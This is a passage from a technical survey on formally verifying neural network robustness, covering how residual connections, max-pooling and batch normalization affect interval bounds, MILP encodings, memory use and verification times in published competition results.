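The last row uses the average for untrained weights spread evenly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. If each neuron in the branch has 144 inputs (a 3 by 3 patch of 16 feature maps), each of the two convolutions widens intervals by a factor of 6. The ReLU between them halves the width, so L is 18 and the skip connection makes little difference.

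For the same L, the plain network's limit is always lower than the residual network's. But a plain network with a small L also shrinks the differences between images, like the contractive networks described earlier.

A residual network with a small L preserves these differences. If two inputs to a block differ by w in some coordinate, the branch can cancel at most Lw of that difference. With L = 0.1 and no ReLU after the addition, at least 43 percent of the difference remains after eight blocks. The widest computed interval is therefore at most five times as wide as the widest true range.

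The limit on how much intervals can widen is lower for a residual network than for a plain one when 1 + L for the residual branches is smaller than L for the plain blocks. For example, eight residual blocks with L = 0.5 widen intervals by at most a factor of 26, while eight plain blocks with L = 2 can widen them by a factor of up to 256. Residual branches could have a small enough L in practice because they only have to learn a correction to x, but this depends on training.

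### How verifiers follow both paths

Interval arithmetic works forward through the network, so the verifier only has to keep the interval of x until it reaches the addition. Backward bounds start from the output and follow these steps at each block:

1. At the addition, copy the coefficients of y to both paths.
2. Pass one copy back through the branch, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line.
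3. Pass the other copy straight back to x, or through the linear layer if the skip path has one.
4. Add the two sets of coefficients at x, and only then continue to earlier layers.

In the example, the skip path contributes x to the lower bound and the branch contributes −x/2 − 1/2, for a total of x/2 − 1/2.

Ladner and colleagues report that the bounding library in α,β-CROWN handles general computation graphs, including residual ones. Some other tools accept only a simple chain of layers. Müller and colleagues describe a benchmark whose networks have several parallel paths. Its proposer combined these paths into a single chain of fully connected layers, with many zero weights, so that more tools could run on it.

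The same method works for a residual block. Extra neurons copy the block's input x from layer to layer alongside the branch. If x comes from a ReLU, it is never negative, so these neurons are always on and need no binary variables. But with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons in the branch's hidden layer, they double the size of both weight matrices.

### Memory

Backward bounds can use a lot of memory on large networks. If a layer and its block's input each have 32 feature maps of 32 by 32, or 32,768 neurons, writing every neuron's bound in terms of the block's input takes about 1.07 billion coefficients, or 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. A verifier that stores them all and keeps separate copies for the block's two paths needs 8.6 gigabytes, or 17.2 if it computes lower and upper bounds together. Most tools in the 2026 competition ran on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

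In practice, most of these coefficients are zero. Two stride-1 3×3 convolutions connect each output to a 5×5 patch of the block's input, and the skip path connects it to the centre of the same patch. A verifier that stores only the patch therefore needs no extra space for the sum of the two paths. It can also bound fewer neurons at a time, which saves memory but leaves less work for the GPU to do in parallel.

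Tuning the ReLUs' lower lines takes more memory. If each bound on each hidden neuron had its own α for every earlier ReLU, a network with 286,820 unstable ReLUs would need about 80 billion α values, or more than 300 gigabytes. Ferrari and colleagues reduce the number by sharing one set among all the neurons in a layer, with separate sets for lower and upper bounds. For a network of this size with 20 layers, the shared sets would need less than 50 megabytes. Sharing also helps with other networks, but it matters more for residual networks because they are often so large.

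Computing the bounds can also take a long time. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested residual networks with 18 or 34 layers and up to nearly a million neurons. DeepPoly, which computes the same kind of backward bounds as CROWN, took around 29 hours on one image. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) presents GPUPoly, which computes equally precise bounds on a GPU, skips zero coefficients and stops early when it can. GPUPoly took 34.5 milliseconds on a 34-layer residual network with nearly a million neurons.

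The GPUPoly experiments also compared full backward bounds with CR-IBP, a faster method that uses interval arithmetic for the hidden neurons. On adversarially trained residual networks, GPUPoly proved 1,299 properties and CR-IBP proved none. This fits the two-path example, although interval bounds also get looser with depth in networks without skip connections. Neither method branches, so their running times cover only the bounding step of an exact verifier.

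### The CIFAR-10 networks

The 2021 competition introduced two residual CIFAR-10 classifiers, ResNet-2B and ResNet-4B. According to Bak and colleagues, ResNet-2B has two blocks and five convolutional layers, while ResNet-4B has four blocks and nine convolutional layers. Both end with two fully connected layers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists layer sizes for ResNet-2B that add up to 6,244 ReLUs, if the first convolutional layer has ReLUs too. This count is uncertain because the paper lists the last block's output as both 1,024 and 2,048 values.

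*ModelVerification.jl* (2024) tested a verification toolbox on both networks, using 100 images partly covered by a randomly placed 6-by-6-pixel black square. ResNet-4B took longer to verify, and more of its properties were true. The paper attributes the longer time to these additional true properties, which it links to the network's extra layers and greater robustness. True properties usually take longer to prove than false ones take to disprove, so the result does not show how much time the extra blocks add by themselves.

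Müller and colleagues report that a later pair of CIFAR-10 networks, SRI ResNet A and B, have the same architecture, with three residual blocks and eight ReLU layers, but that B was trained against a stronger attack. The benchmark therefore tests the effect of training, not of the residual structure. For each image, the proposers searched for the smallest radius, up to 0.005, at which an attack succeeds, and set the radius for verification to at most 0.7 times that value.

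### Larger networks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

In 2022, the α,β-CROWN team proposed five much larger residual networks. Four classify CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels and images the same size as CIFAR-10's, and one classifies TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The radius is 1/255 for all five. The table gives Müller and colleagues' figures for each network, as shares of the test images. The last column divides the share CROWN proved robust by the share that survived an attack.

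| Network | Blocks | ReLUs | Survived attack | Proved by CROWN | Proved, of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 small | 4 | 55,460 | 37.9% | 20.1% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 medium | 8 | 55,460 | 40.4% | 29.1% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 large | 8 | 286,820 | 39.3% | 29.9% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100 super | 9 | 68,836 | 38.8% | 27.5% | 71% |
| TinyImageNet medium | 8 | 172,296 | 21.9% | 13.5% | 62% |

The medium CIFAR-100 network has twice as many blocks as the small one but the same number of ReLUs, if the identical counts are not a misprint. The team trained both with the same mix of adversarial training and training on bounds. CROWN proved a larger share of the surviving images on the deeper network. If looseness simply compounded with depth, we would expect the opposite. But the medium network also has nearly twice as many parameters, and there is only one trained copy of each, so the difference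 may not be due to depth. CROWN also does not branch, so the result does not measure exact verification time.

Training strongly affects these results. The team found that networks trained only on bounds were less accurate but easy to verify with interval arithmetic, while those trained only adversarially could not be verified at all. The team mixed the two methods to get networks between these extremes.

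The competition now uses only the medium and large CIFAR-100 networks, with 100 images each, and the TinyImageNet network, with 200. Kaulen and colleagues report a time limit of 100 seconds per image. The proposers removed images that CROWN could prove robust, but kept some with known counterexamples. The table shows the share of images each verifier solved in the last two competitions.

| Verifier | CIFAR-100, 2025 | CIFAR-100, 2026 | TinyImageNet, 2025 | TinyImageNet, 2026 |
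|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 64.5% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 79.0% | did not enter | 89.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 56.0% | 68.5% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| PyRAT | 43.0% | 59.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |

The table leaves out NNV, which reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 images in 2025. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 images that year, so if those counterexamples were valid, at least 19 of NNV's proofs were wrong. When the organizers allowed a small numerical tolerance in checking counterexamples, NNV received 19 penalties. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

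The shares solved don't show which networks are harder, because removing every image that CROWN can prove leaves a harder selection for networks on which CROWN does well. On the large CIFAR-100 network, for example, CROWN proved 76 percent of the surviving images, so the competition draws its true properties from the remaining 24 percent.

Ladner and colleagues list the time for each CIFAR-100 image in 2026 without naming the network, but the times change abruptly after the first 100 images. On true properties, α,β-CROWN typically took about 19 seconds for the first 100 images and 24 for the second 100, while another verifier, Bright, took about 29 and 70. The second 100 were probably run on the large network, which has five times as many ReLUs. About a fifth of the images in each half were not solved by any verifier, so the larger network seems to have increased the time per image without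 making many more images too hard to solve.

Many of α,β-CROWN's times in each half are almost identical. These images probably needed little or no branching, and most of the time went into a fixed amount of initial computation. If so, the times mainly measure how long it takes to compute the bounds on each network, not how many subproblems the search needs.

### Removing the skip connections

No published experiment appears to compare exact verification times for a residual network with and without its skip connections. The effect of skip connections on verification time has therefore not been measured separately from the effects of depth, size and training.

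Removing residual connections from a trained network changes the function it computes, and a network retrained without them may perform worse. *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (2024) trained and verified networks that reconstruct signals from a few measurements. Skip connections from the first layer were critical to the network's correctness in all but the easiest settings. Comparing verification times with and without these connections would then mean comparing a network that solves the task with one that does not.

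A residual network can be rewritten as a single chain of layers that computes the same function. But the chain needs extra neurons to carry the input x past the branch, so it still has two paths from the same input. Any difference in verification time between the two versions would therefore show how efficiently the verifier handles each format, not how skip connections affect the bounds.

A more useful experiment would be to train several residual and plain networks of the same depth and width, choose pairs with similar accuracy, and verify them on the same images at the same radii. Networks with only a few blocks would work best, since plain networks of that depth are still easy to train. Recording the number of unstable neurons and subproblems as well as the verification time would help show whether any difference in time came from the bounds.

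## Max-pooling

Unlike a residual connection, a max-pooling layer adds cases for the verifier to consider. It divides each feature map into small windows, usually 2 by 2, and keeps only the largest value in each. Each output is linear only while the same element of its window stays largest. Ehlers therefore gives a max-pooling neuron one phase for each element of its window, so a 2 by 2 window has four phases, while a ReLU has two.

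### Encoding a maximum

Tjeng and colleagues encode a maximum directly in a MILP. Let y be the largest of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, where each xᵢ has bounds lᵢ and uᵢ. Each element gets a variable aᵢ that can only be 0 or 1, and the constraints are:

- y ≥ xᵢ for every i
- y ≤ xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ) for every i, where Uᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other elements
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ = 1

Setting a₂ = 1 forces y = x₂, and the first constraint then requires x₂ to be at least as large as the other elements. The four variables add up to 1, so each window has only four possible combinations instead of sixteen.

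A verifier that supports only ReLUs can encode max-pooling with the identity max(a, b) = max(a − b, 0) + b. For a 2 by 2 window, it computes max(a, b) and max(c, d), then takes the larger of the two. This adds three ReLUs, each potentially unstable, in two layers. The window has four phases, one for each input that could be the largest, but the three ReLUs have eight combinations of phases. For example, if max(a, b) is larger than max(c, d), the output doesn't depend on whether c or d is larger, but the two cases are still separate combinations of ReLU phases. Ehlers's verifier Planet handles maxima directly, which avoids the extra ReLUs.

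The conversion can also loosen bounds. Interval arithmetic applied directly to a maximum gives a range from the highest lower bound to the highest upper bound, which is never wider than the widest input interval. In the converted form, b reaches the output by two paths, as the input of a residual block does. If all four elements lie between 0 and 2, so does their maximum, but interval arithmetic on the converted form gives a range of 0 to 4 after the first round and 0 to 8 after the second.

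### Counting the comparisons

The first layer of the small convolutional MNIST network of Tjeng and colleagues moves its filters two pixels at a time and produces sixteen 14 by 14 feature maps. Moving the filters one pixel at a time would produce sixteen 28 by 28 maps, which pooling could then reduce to 14 by 14. The table compares the options. Each output is a piecewise-linear function of the convolution outputs that feed it, and the last column gives the number of linear pieces.

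| First stage | ReLUs | Comparisons | Linear pieces per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution, ReLU | 3,136 | 0 | 2 |
| Convolution, ReLU, average pooling | 12,544 | 0 | 16 |
| Convolution, ReLU, max-pooling | 12,544 | 9,408 | 5 |
| Convolution, max-pooling, ReLU | 3,136 | 9,408 | 5 |

Max-pooling here has 3,136 windows, which require up to 9,408 comparisons. Strided convolutions and average pooling are linear, so they add no comparisons, but average pooling still needs the ReLUs on the larger feature maps before pooling.

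The last two rows describe the same function. A ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so taking the maximum before or after it gives the same result. Pooling first cuts the number of ReLUs to a quarter.

Max-pooling is harder to relax than average pooling, even though it has fewer linear pieces. Its output is either 0 or the largest element, while the four ReLUs in average pooling can be on or off in sixteen combinations. Suppose all four convolution outputs lie between −1 and 1. The points (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1) both have a maximum of 1, and their midpoint is (0, 0, 0, 0). Any convex relaxation must therefore allow an output of 1 at the midpoint, where the true output is 0. With average pooling, the triangle relaxation allows at most 1/2 there.

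### Ruling out elements that never win

Many comparisons are stable. If an element's upper bound is below another element's lower bound, the first element can never be the maximum, and the verifier can drop it. Suppose the elements of a window have ranges of 3 to 5, 1 to 4, 0 to 2 and −1 to 1. The first is always at least 3, so the last two drop out and only the comparison between the first and second remains. If the second element's upper bound were 2.5, the first would always be the maximum, and the verifier could replace the max operation with that element.

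Neighbouring convolution outputs share pixels, so comparing their separate ranges can fail to show that one output is always larger. For example, let a = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and b = (x₂ + x₃)/2, with x₁ between 3 and 4, x₂ between 0 and 4, and x₃ between 1 and 2. The range of a is 1.5 to 4 and that of b is 0.5 to 3, so they overlap. But a − b = (x₁ − x₃)/2 is at least 0.5, so a is always larger. A verifier can establish this by bounding the difference directly, which requires an extra bound computation for each comparison.

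A comparison that would be stable after the ReLU can also be unstable if pooling comes first. If a lies between −3 and −1 and b between −4 and 2, applying the ReLUs first turns a into 0 and leaves max(b, 0), which is one unstable ReLU. Pooling first leaves two unstable steps, the comparison of a with b and the ReLU after it. A verifier can avoid this by treating 0 as an extra element of the window, which rules out a as the maximum.

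### Three linear bounds on the maximum

When several elements could still be the maximum, the verifier needs a relaxation. The lower bounds on the output y are simple, since y is at least as large as every element. The upper bounds differ between verifiers.

Planet, which is an exact verifier, uses

y ≤ L + (x₁ − l₁) + … + (xₙ − lₙ),

where L is the highest of the lower bounds. Ehlers calls its constraints the tightest possible linear ones. That is true of constraints that use only the elements' lower bounds, but upper bounds allow tighter ones.

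CNN-Abs, the exact verifier that removes parts of a convolutional network before searching, uses both. Ostrovsky and colleagues give it upper bounds of the form

y ≤ λ + Σ max(uᵢ − λ, 0) · (xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ),

once with λ = L and once with λ equal to the smallest upper bound that is at least L. A third bound depends only on the element with the highest upper bound. If this element is x, with bounds l and u, and the second-highest upper bound in the window is s, then

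y ≤ s + (u − s)(x − l)/(u − l).

The third method, from *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is an incomplete verifier for networks with max-pooling. It compares the elements one after another, converts each comparison to a ReLU and applies the triangle's upper line. To save time, it bounds the difference between two values using their separate ranges, so in the example with shared pixels it would fail to detect that one element is always the largest.

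The table compares the three upper bounds for a between 0 and 4 and b between 1 and 3. Planet's bound is a + b, CAPM's is (a + b + 3)/2, and CNN-Abs's is the smaller of 3a/4 + b and 3 + a/4.

| a | b | True maximum | Planet | CNN-Abs | CAPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

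CNN-Abs is exact at all four corners of the region, and for two elements no convex relaxation can be tighter. Planet's bound improves if the verifier also caps y at its maximum, 4, but the bound in the last row is still 4.

Ostrovsky and colleagues proved that their bounds are at least as tight as the best earlier ones combined, including Planet's. The gain can be modest. On a small example network, the earlier bounds and interval arithmetic both gave an upper bound of 7 on the output, and the new bounds lowered it to 6.5. They did not report how much verification time the new bounds save on their own.

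### CAPM's results

Bai and colleagues compared CAPM with other incomplete verifiers, including DeepPoly and PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons together. The table shows some of their MNIST results, with the number of images verified out of 100 and the mean time per image.

| Network | Training | ε | CAPM | DeepPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3 hidden layers | Standard | 0.03 | 65 (1.1 s) | 40 (9.5 s) | 79 (230 s) |
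| Medium, 3 hidden layers | Adversarial | 0.04 | 89 (4.6 s) | 87 (11 s) | 93 (59 s) |
| Large, 7 hidden layers | Standard | 0.01 | 73 (338 s) | 86 (1,493 s) | 86 (5,560 s) |

PRIMA verified at least as many images as CAPM in all nine MNIST tests but took much longer. CAPM did far better on CIFAR-10. On the small network at ε = 0.0024, CAPM verified 87.5 percent of the images, while PRIMA verified 26 percent and DeepPoly 25 percent. One likely reason is that DeepPoly's upper bound on an undecided maximum is a constant, so the bound no longer depends on the input.

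Bai and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on three other MNIST networks. On the smallest one, with standard training and ε = 0.03, CAPM verified 66 of 98 images and α,β-CROWN verified none. But they counted every image on which α,β-CROWN started branching as unverified, because branching needed more than 13 gigabytes of GPU memory or more than five minutes per image. The comparison therefore covers α,β-CROWN's initial bounds, not its exact verification. The memory problem may come partly from a setting they changed to get branching to run at all. The change appears to make the verifier treat convolutions as full matrices.

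### Exact verification of pooled networks

The CollisionDetection network has a max-pooling layer but is tiny. Ostrovsky and colleagues tested CNN-Abs on three larger MNIST networks. Networks A and B have two blocks, each with a convolution, a ReLU layer and a max-pooling layer. A has one feature map per layer and B has two. Network C is B with a third block. The table shows how many of 100 robustness problems CNN-Abs solved at each radius, with a limit of one hour per problem. The ReLU and comparison counts follow from the layer sizes.

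| Network | ReLUs | Comparisons | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 860 | 615 | 100 | 94 | 87 |
| B | 1,680 | 1,230 | 97 | 67 | 22 |
| C | 1,712 | 1,254 | 79 | 22 | 5 |

Going from A to B doubles the number of feature maps and greatly reduces the number of problems solved at the two larger radii. Going from B to C adds only 32 ReLUs and 24 comparisons, about 2 percent, but the number solved at ε = 0.02 falls from 67 to 22. The number solved by Marabou on its own also falls, from 51 to 15. The small increase in cases can hardly explain such a drop, which supports the claim that depth makes verification harder. The evidence is not conclusive, because there is only one trained copy of each network and C is much less accurate than B (86.6 against 96.2 percent).

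VNN-COMP includes a far larger network with max-pooling, the image classifier VGG-16. Kaulen and colleagues report that it has 138 million parameters and describe properties that allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The standard VGG-16 design has about 13.6 million ReLUs and 1.5 million pooling windows, which involve up to 4.6 million comparisons.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of this benchmark's properties in the 2026 competition. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The time limits totalled six hours, an average of 20 minutes per property. Five other verifiers were entered but do not appear in the results, which leave out any verifier that timed out on every property.

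A network of this size can be verified only if nearly all of its neurons are stable. When one pixel changes, for example, the two convolutions before the first pooling layer spread the change to a 5 by 5 patch of each feature map. The patch touches nine pooling windows in each of 64 maps, so at most 1,728 of the layer's 2.4 million comparisons can be unstable. The change spreads further in later layers, but a small change may still leave most comparisons there stable.

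Three other benchmarks in the 2026 competition have max-pooling layers. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on all four.

| Benchmark | Other nonlinear functions | Properties | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ReLU | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| CCTSDB YOLO (object detection) | ReLU, clipping | 39 | 11 | 28 |
| Collins Aerospace | Leaky ReLU, squaring | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | Sign function | 45 | 0 | 36 |

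No verifier proved any of the traffic-sign properties. These networks also use the sign function, which jumps between −1 and 1 and is hard to bound near 0, so max-pooling may not be the reason. The nine properties that α,β-CROWN left unsolved may also be false. Three other verifiers also solved all 39 CCTSDB properties, which were probably easier because only two inputs vary.

### A report from practitioners

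In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) try to verify a network that guides a small robotic car along a track. They conclude that max-pooling layers are "typically too complicated for verification", citing a 2020 paper. Their network takes a 112 by 112 greyscale image and has two convolutional layers, each followed by a ReLU layer and 2 by 2 max-pooling. Three fully connected layers and the smooth, S-shaped tanh function come after these. The pooling layers have 3,920 windows and up to 11,760 comparisons, about one four-hundredth as many of each as VGG-16.

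Most of the failures that Bukhari and colleagues report had little to do with search time:

- Reluplex and BaB rejected the network within half a second because it contained unsupported operations.
- The verifier nnenum stopped with a general error.
- ERAN returned an inconclusive answer after five seconds.
- α,β-CROWN was not suited, without modification, to a network that predicts coordinates instead of a label.

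NNV did compute bounds, but they were almost useless. At a radius of 0.001, the bounds on the horizontal position of the track's centre were pixels 9 and 107. Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the range could also be wide because NNV's bounds are loose. They also note that many tools do not support tanh, so max-pooling is not the only obstacle.

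Their conclusion is therefore too strong as a description of current verifiers. The leading tools support max-pooling and can prove properties of very large networks that use it. However, the VGG-16 results also show that several verifiers still cannot. Whether a network with max-pooling is practical to verify depends on the verifier and on how many comparisons the perturbation leaves unstable.

### Replacing max-pooling

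None of these experiments measures how much time strides or average pooling would save over max-pooling, which would be more useful to know when designing a network to be verified. Bai and colleagues came closest when they added max-pooling to three standard benchmark architectures and adjusted the strides and padding to keep the number of parameters similar. But they tested only the versions with max-pooling, and their own verifier is incomplete.

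A matched comparison of the three kinds of layer should also include a version that applies max-pooling before the ReLUs. This changes the number of ReLUs but not the function the network computes, so any difference in verification time from the usual order would come entirely from how the verifier handles the two layers.

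## Batch normalization

Most modern image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which keep the values inside the network on a standard scale during training. Once training ends, these layers are linear, so unlike max-pooling they add no cases for a verifier to consider. They can still affect verification time, because a network trained with them learns different weights than it would without them.

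### In training and in use

Training works through the data in small groups of examples called mini-batches. A batch normalization layer usually sits between a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neuron's pre-activation value z over the current mini-batch, and replaces z with

γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Training adjusts the scale γ and the shift β along with the weights, starting from γ = 1 and β = 0. In practice, σ includes a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A convolutional layer uses one set of these numbers for each feature map.

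During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its mini-batch. After training, the layer replaces μ and σ with running averages recorded during training. All four numbers are then constants, so the layer is a linear function of z. For this reason, Tjeng et al. and Bunel et al. both count batch normalization among the operations their verifiers can handle.

### Folding it into the neighbouring layer

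Two linear steps in a row can be merged into one. If the weighted sum has weights W and constant b, the merged layer has

W′ = γW/σ and b′ = γ(b − μ)/σ + β

For example, take a neuron that computes 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, with μ = 3, σ = 2, γ = 3 and β = 0.5. The folded neuron computes 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 2.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the original neuron gives 3, which batch normalization turns into 3 × (3 − 3)/2 + 0.5 = 0.5. The folded neuron also gives 0.5.

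Folding doesn't tighten or loosen interval bounds, because interval arithmetic loses nothing when it rescales one number at a time. The main benefit is compatibility, since many verifiers do not support batch normalization layers. This is partly why the conversion tool presented in *DNNV* (2021) folds them. The folded network computes the same function in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a computer can change its outputs slightly. *To Fold or Not to Fold* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) reports a change of up to 0.000001 in total over 1,000 values, which could only matter for a property that holds by a tiny margin.

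Folding is harder when the normalization comes after the ReLU. The normalization then has to be folded into the next layer, whose weights become γW/σ and whose constant becomes b + W(β − γμ/σ). If that layer is a convolution that pads its input with zeros, the folded layer gives wrong values at the edges of an image. Suppose the normalization computes 2y − 1 and the filter adds two neighbouring values. At the edge, one of these values is a padding zero, so the correct result is 2y − 1. The folded filter has weights of 2 and 2 and a constant of −2, so it gives 2y − 2. Padding with 0.5 instead of 0 corrects this, because the normalization maps 0.5 to 0.

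In some residual networks, a block's input x goes both to the skip path and to a normalization layer followed by a ReLU. Folding the normalization into the layer that computes x would also rescale the copy on the skip path. Yvinec and colleagues show that a later layer can sometimes undo this change, but only if the copy reaches a layer with adjustable weights before it reaches an activation function. Otherwise, folding would change what the network computes.

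A verifier can keep a batch normalization layer as a separate linear step. *DNNV*, for example, converts it into an equivalent convolution if no suitable layer comes before it. In a MILP, the layer adds linear equations but no binary variables. Batch normalization therefore adds no case distinctions, whether or not it is folded into another layer, and any substantial effect on verification time must come from the weights and constants that training produces.

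### What centring does to unstable neurons

Suppose that, without batch normalization, a neuron's pre-activation values over many images follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, and that the verifier's bounds lie 0.3 on either side of each value. The neuron is then unstable for images where its value is between −0.3 and 0.3, which is about 8 percent of them.

Batch normalization with γ = 1 and β = 0 moves the mean of the neuron's input to 0 and doubles its scale, so the bounds lie 0.6 on either side of the input for each image. This makes the neuron unstable for about 45 percent of images. The table also covers the case where training then learns a negative β.

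| Values before the ReLU | Always off | Unstable | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not normalized, mean −1 | 91.9% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Normalized, β = 0 | 27.4% | 45.1% | 27.4% |
| Normalized, β = −1 | 65.5% | 29.0% | 5.5% |
| Normalized, β = −2 | 91.9% | 7.6% | 0.5% |

In a layer of 100 such neurons, centring would raise the typical number of unstable ones from 8 to 45 and the worst-case number of phase combinations from 256 to about 35 trillion. The whole increase comes from moving the mean, because rescaling alone never makes a stable neuron unstable.

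A shift of −2 undoes the effect. Whether batch normalization makes neurons unstable therefore depends on the shifts learned during training and on where the values would have been without normalization. If their mean would have been close to 0 anyway, centring changes little.

### Where trained networks change phase

The inputs at which a neuron's pre-activation is 0 form a boundary between its two phases. A first-layer neuron is unstable when this boundary crosses the input region. *Batch Normalization Explained* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) proved that subtracting the mini-batch mean minimizes the average squared distance between a layer's boundaries and the mini-batch. If β is 0, every boundary in the layer passes through the average of the layer's inputs.

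Learned shifts move the boundaries away from this average. *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how far. It compares networks trained with and without batch normalization on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with the same architecture and training settings within each pair. For each of three hidden layers, it measures the share of boundaries that cross a box of radius r around the average input. A boundary crosses the box exactly when the magnitude of the neuron's value at the centre is less than r times the sum of its absolute weights. Interval arithmetic uses the same condition to classify a first-layer neuron as unstable.

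In all three layers and on all three datasets, at least as many boundaries crossed the box with batch normalization as without it at every radius of 0.01 or more. At smaller radii, fewer boundaries sometimes crossed with batch normalization, but the difference was at most 5 percentage points. If pixels range from 0 to 1, the common CIFAR-10 radius of 2/255 is just below 0.01 and 8/255 is above it.

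These measurements support the illustration, but they do not count unstable neurons in a verification problem. The boxes surround the average of the data, while a robustness property concerns a particular image, which may be far from the average. For the second and third layers, each box is a region of the layer's own inputs, whose scale can differ between the two networks. Qi and colleagues also did not match the two networks for accuracy.

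For networks with only two inputs, the linear pieces inside a box could be counted exactly. Each piece corresponds to a combination of phases that occurs for some inputs in the box. The table compares networks with one hidden layer to networks of the same width with several.

| Dataset | Hidden layers × width | Without batch normalization | With | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Quantiles | 1 × 128 | 2,238 | 6,552 | 2.9 |
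| Gaussian Quantiles | 3 × 128 | 29,351 | 161,100 | 5.5 |
| Two Moons | 1 × 64 | 1,138 | 1,712 | 1.5 |
| Two Moons | 3 × 64 | 5,868 | 30,434 | 5.2 |
| Random Uniform | 1 × 32 | 267 | 452 | 1.7 |
| Random Uniform | 5 × 32 | 2,617 | 38,255 | 14.6 |

Batch normalization increased the number of pieces in every case, and by a larger factor in the deeper networks. In the one-layer networks, most of the increase came from boundaries crossing each other inside the box, not from additional boundaries entering it. The two networks in each pair had the same number of pieces before training, so the difference arose during training.

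One positive bound can settle many pieces at once, so more pieces do not necessarily mean a longer search. The boxes are also 2 to 5 units wide, far wider than a typical perturbation.

Each network was also trained for only 400 steps (100 passes through 200 examples in mini-batches of 64), and longer training may change the comparison. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) estimated how many boundaries pass close to individual data points. They evaluated the network at several points around each data point and counted the neurons whose sign differed between these points. Every neuron counted this way changes phase nearby, but the method can miss others.

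In an MNIST network without batch normalization, the count fell, rose and then fell again after about 10,000 steps. During this last fall, boundaries moved away from the training images and towards the places where the predicted label changes. The network became more resistant to attacks at about the same time. Humayun and colleagues report that this late improvement does not happen with batch normalization. A network trained for a long time without batch normalization might therefore have fewer unstable neurons around typical images, but the researchers did not test this with a verifier.

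### From unstable neurons to verification time

No published experiment appears to compare exact verification times, or the number of unstable neurons, with and without batch normalization at matched accuracy and radius. The evidence that batch normalization slows verification is therefore indirect. It seems to put more boundaries near the data, and networks with fewer unstable neurons are usually faster to verify.

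The second of these claims has good experimental support. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) added a penalty for unstable ReLUs to the training of MNIST networks and kept everything else the same. With a strong penalty, a network had 16 percent as many unstable ReLUs and was 65 times as fast to verify, but its test accuracy was 1 percentage point lower. Weaker penalties that lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point made verification 4 to 13 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, verification was only 1.6 to 3.7 times as fast.

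The link does not always hold. When Liu and colleagues combined their method for stabilizing neurons with three other training methods, verification time fell in 31 of 36 comparisons and rose in the other five.

We can't infer from these speedups how much time batch normalization adds, because it changes more than the number of unstable neurons. It can also make a network more accurate and may give it larger margins, which make proofs easier. If a network with batch normalization had more unstable neurons but larger margins, it could take more or less time to verify.

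Matching accuracy also takes more than training one network of each kind. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that many published training methods had been poorly tuned, and that comparing a single setting of each can give a misleading ranking. They recommend comparing methods over the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and proven robustness. Networks with and without batch normalization would likewise each need tuning before a comparison, since their best training settings may differ.

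### Batch normalization in interval-based training

The clearest measurements with and without batch normalization come from training on interval bounds. Shi and colleagues found that most neurons trained this way end up always off. Switching a neuron off reduces its output interval to zero width, so this training tends to produce such neurons, but too many of them make a network less accurate.

To counteract this, Shi and colleagues added batch normalization after every convolutional and fully connected hidden layer, computing the means and standard deviations from unperturbed images. They tested batch normalization's two operations separately on a 7-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. In the table, the unstable share is what remains after subtracting the other two shares. Verified error is the share of test images that interval arithmetic could not prove robust.

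| Centring | Rescaling | Always on | Always off | Unstable | Test error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.4% | 90.6% | 2.1% | 57.4% | 69.9% |
| Yes | No | 13.5% | 84.7% | 1.8% | 55.4% | 68.1% |
| No | Yes | 16.9% | 80.4% | 2.7% | 54.4% | 67.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 21.3% | 75.9% | 2.8% | 51.7% | 65.6% |

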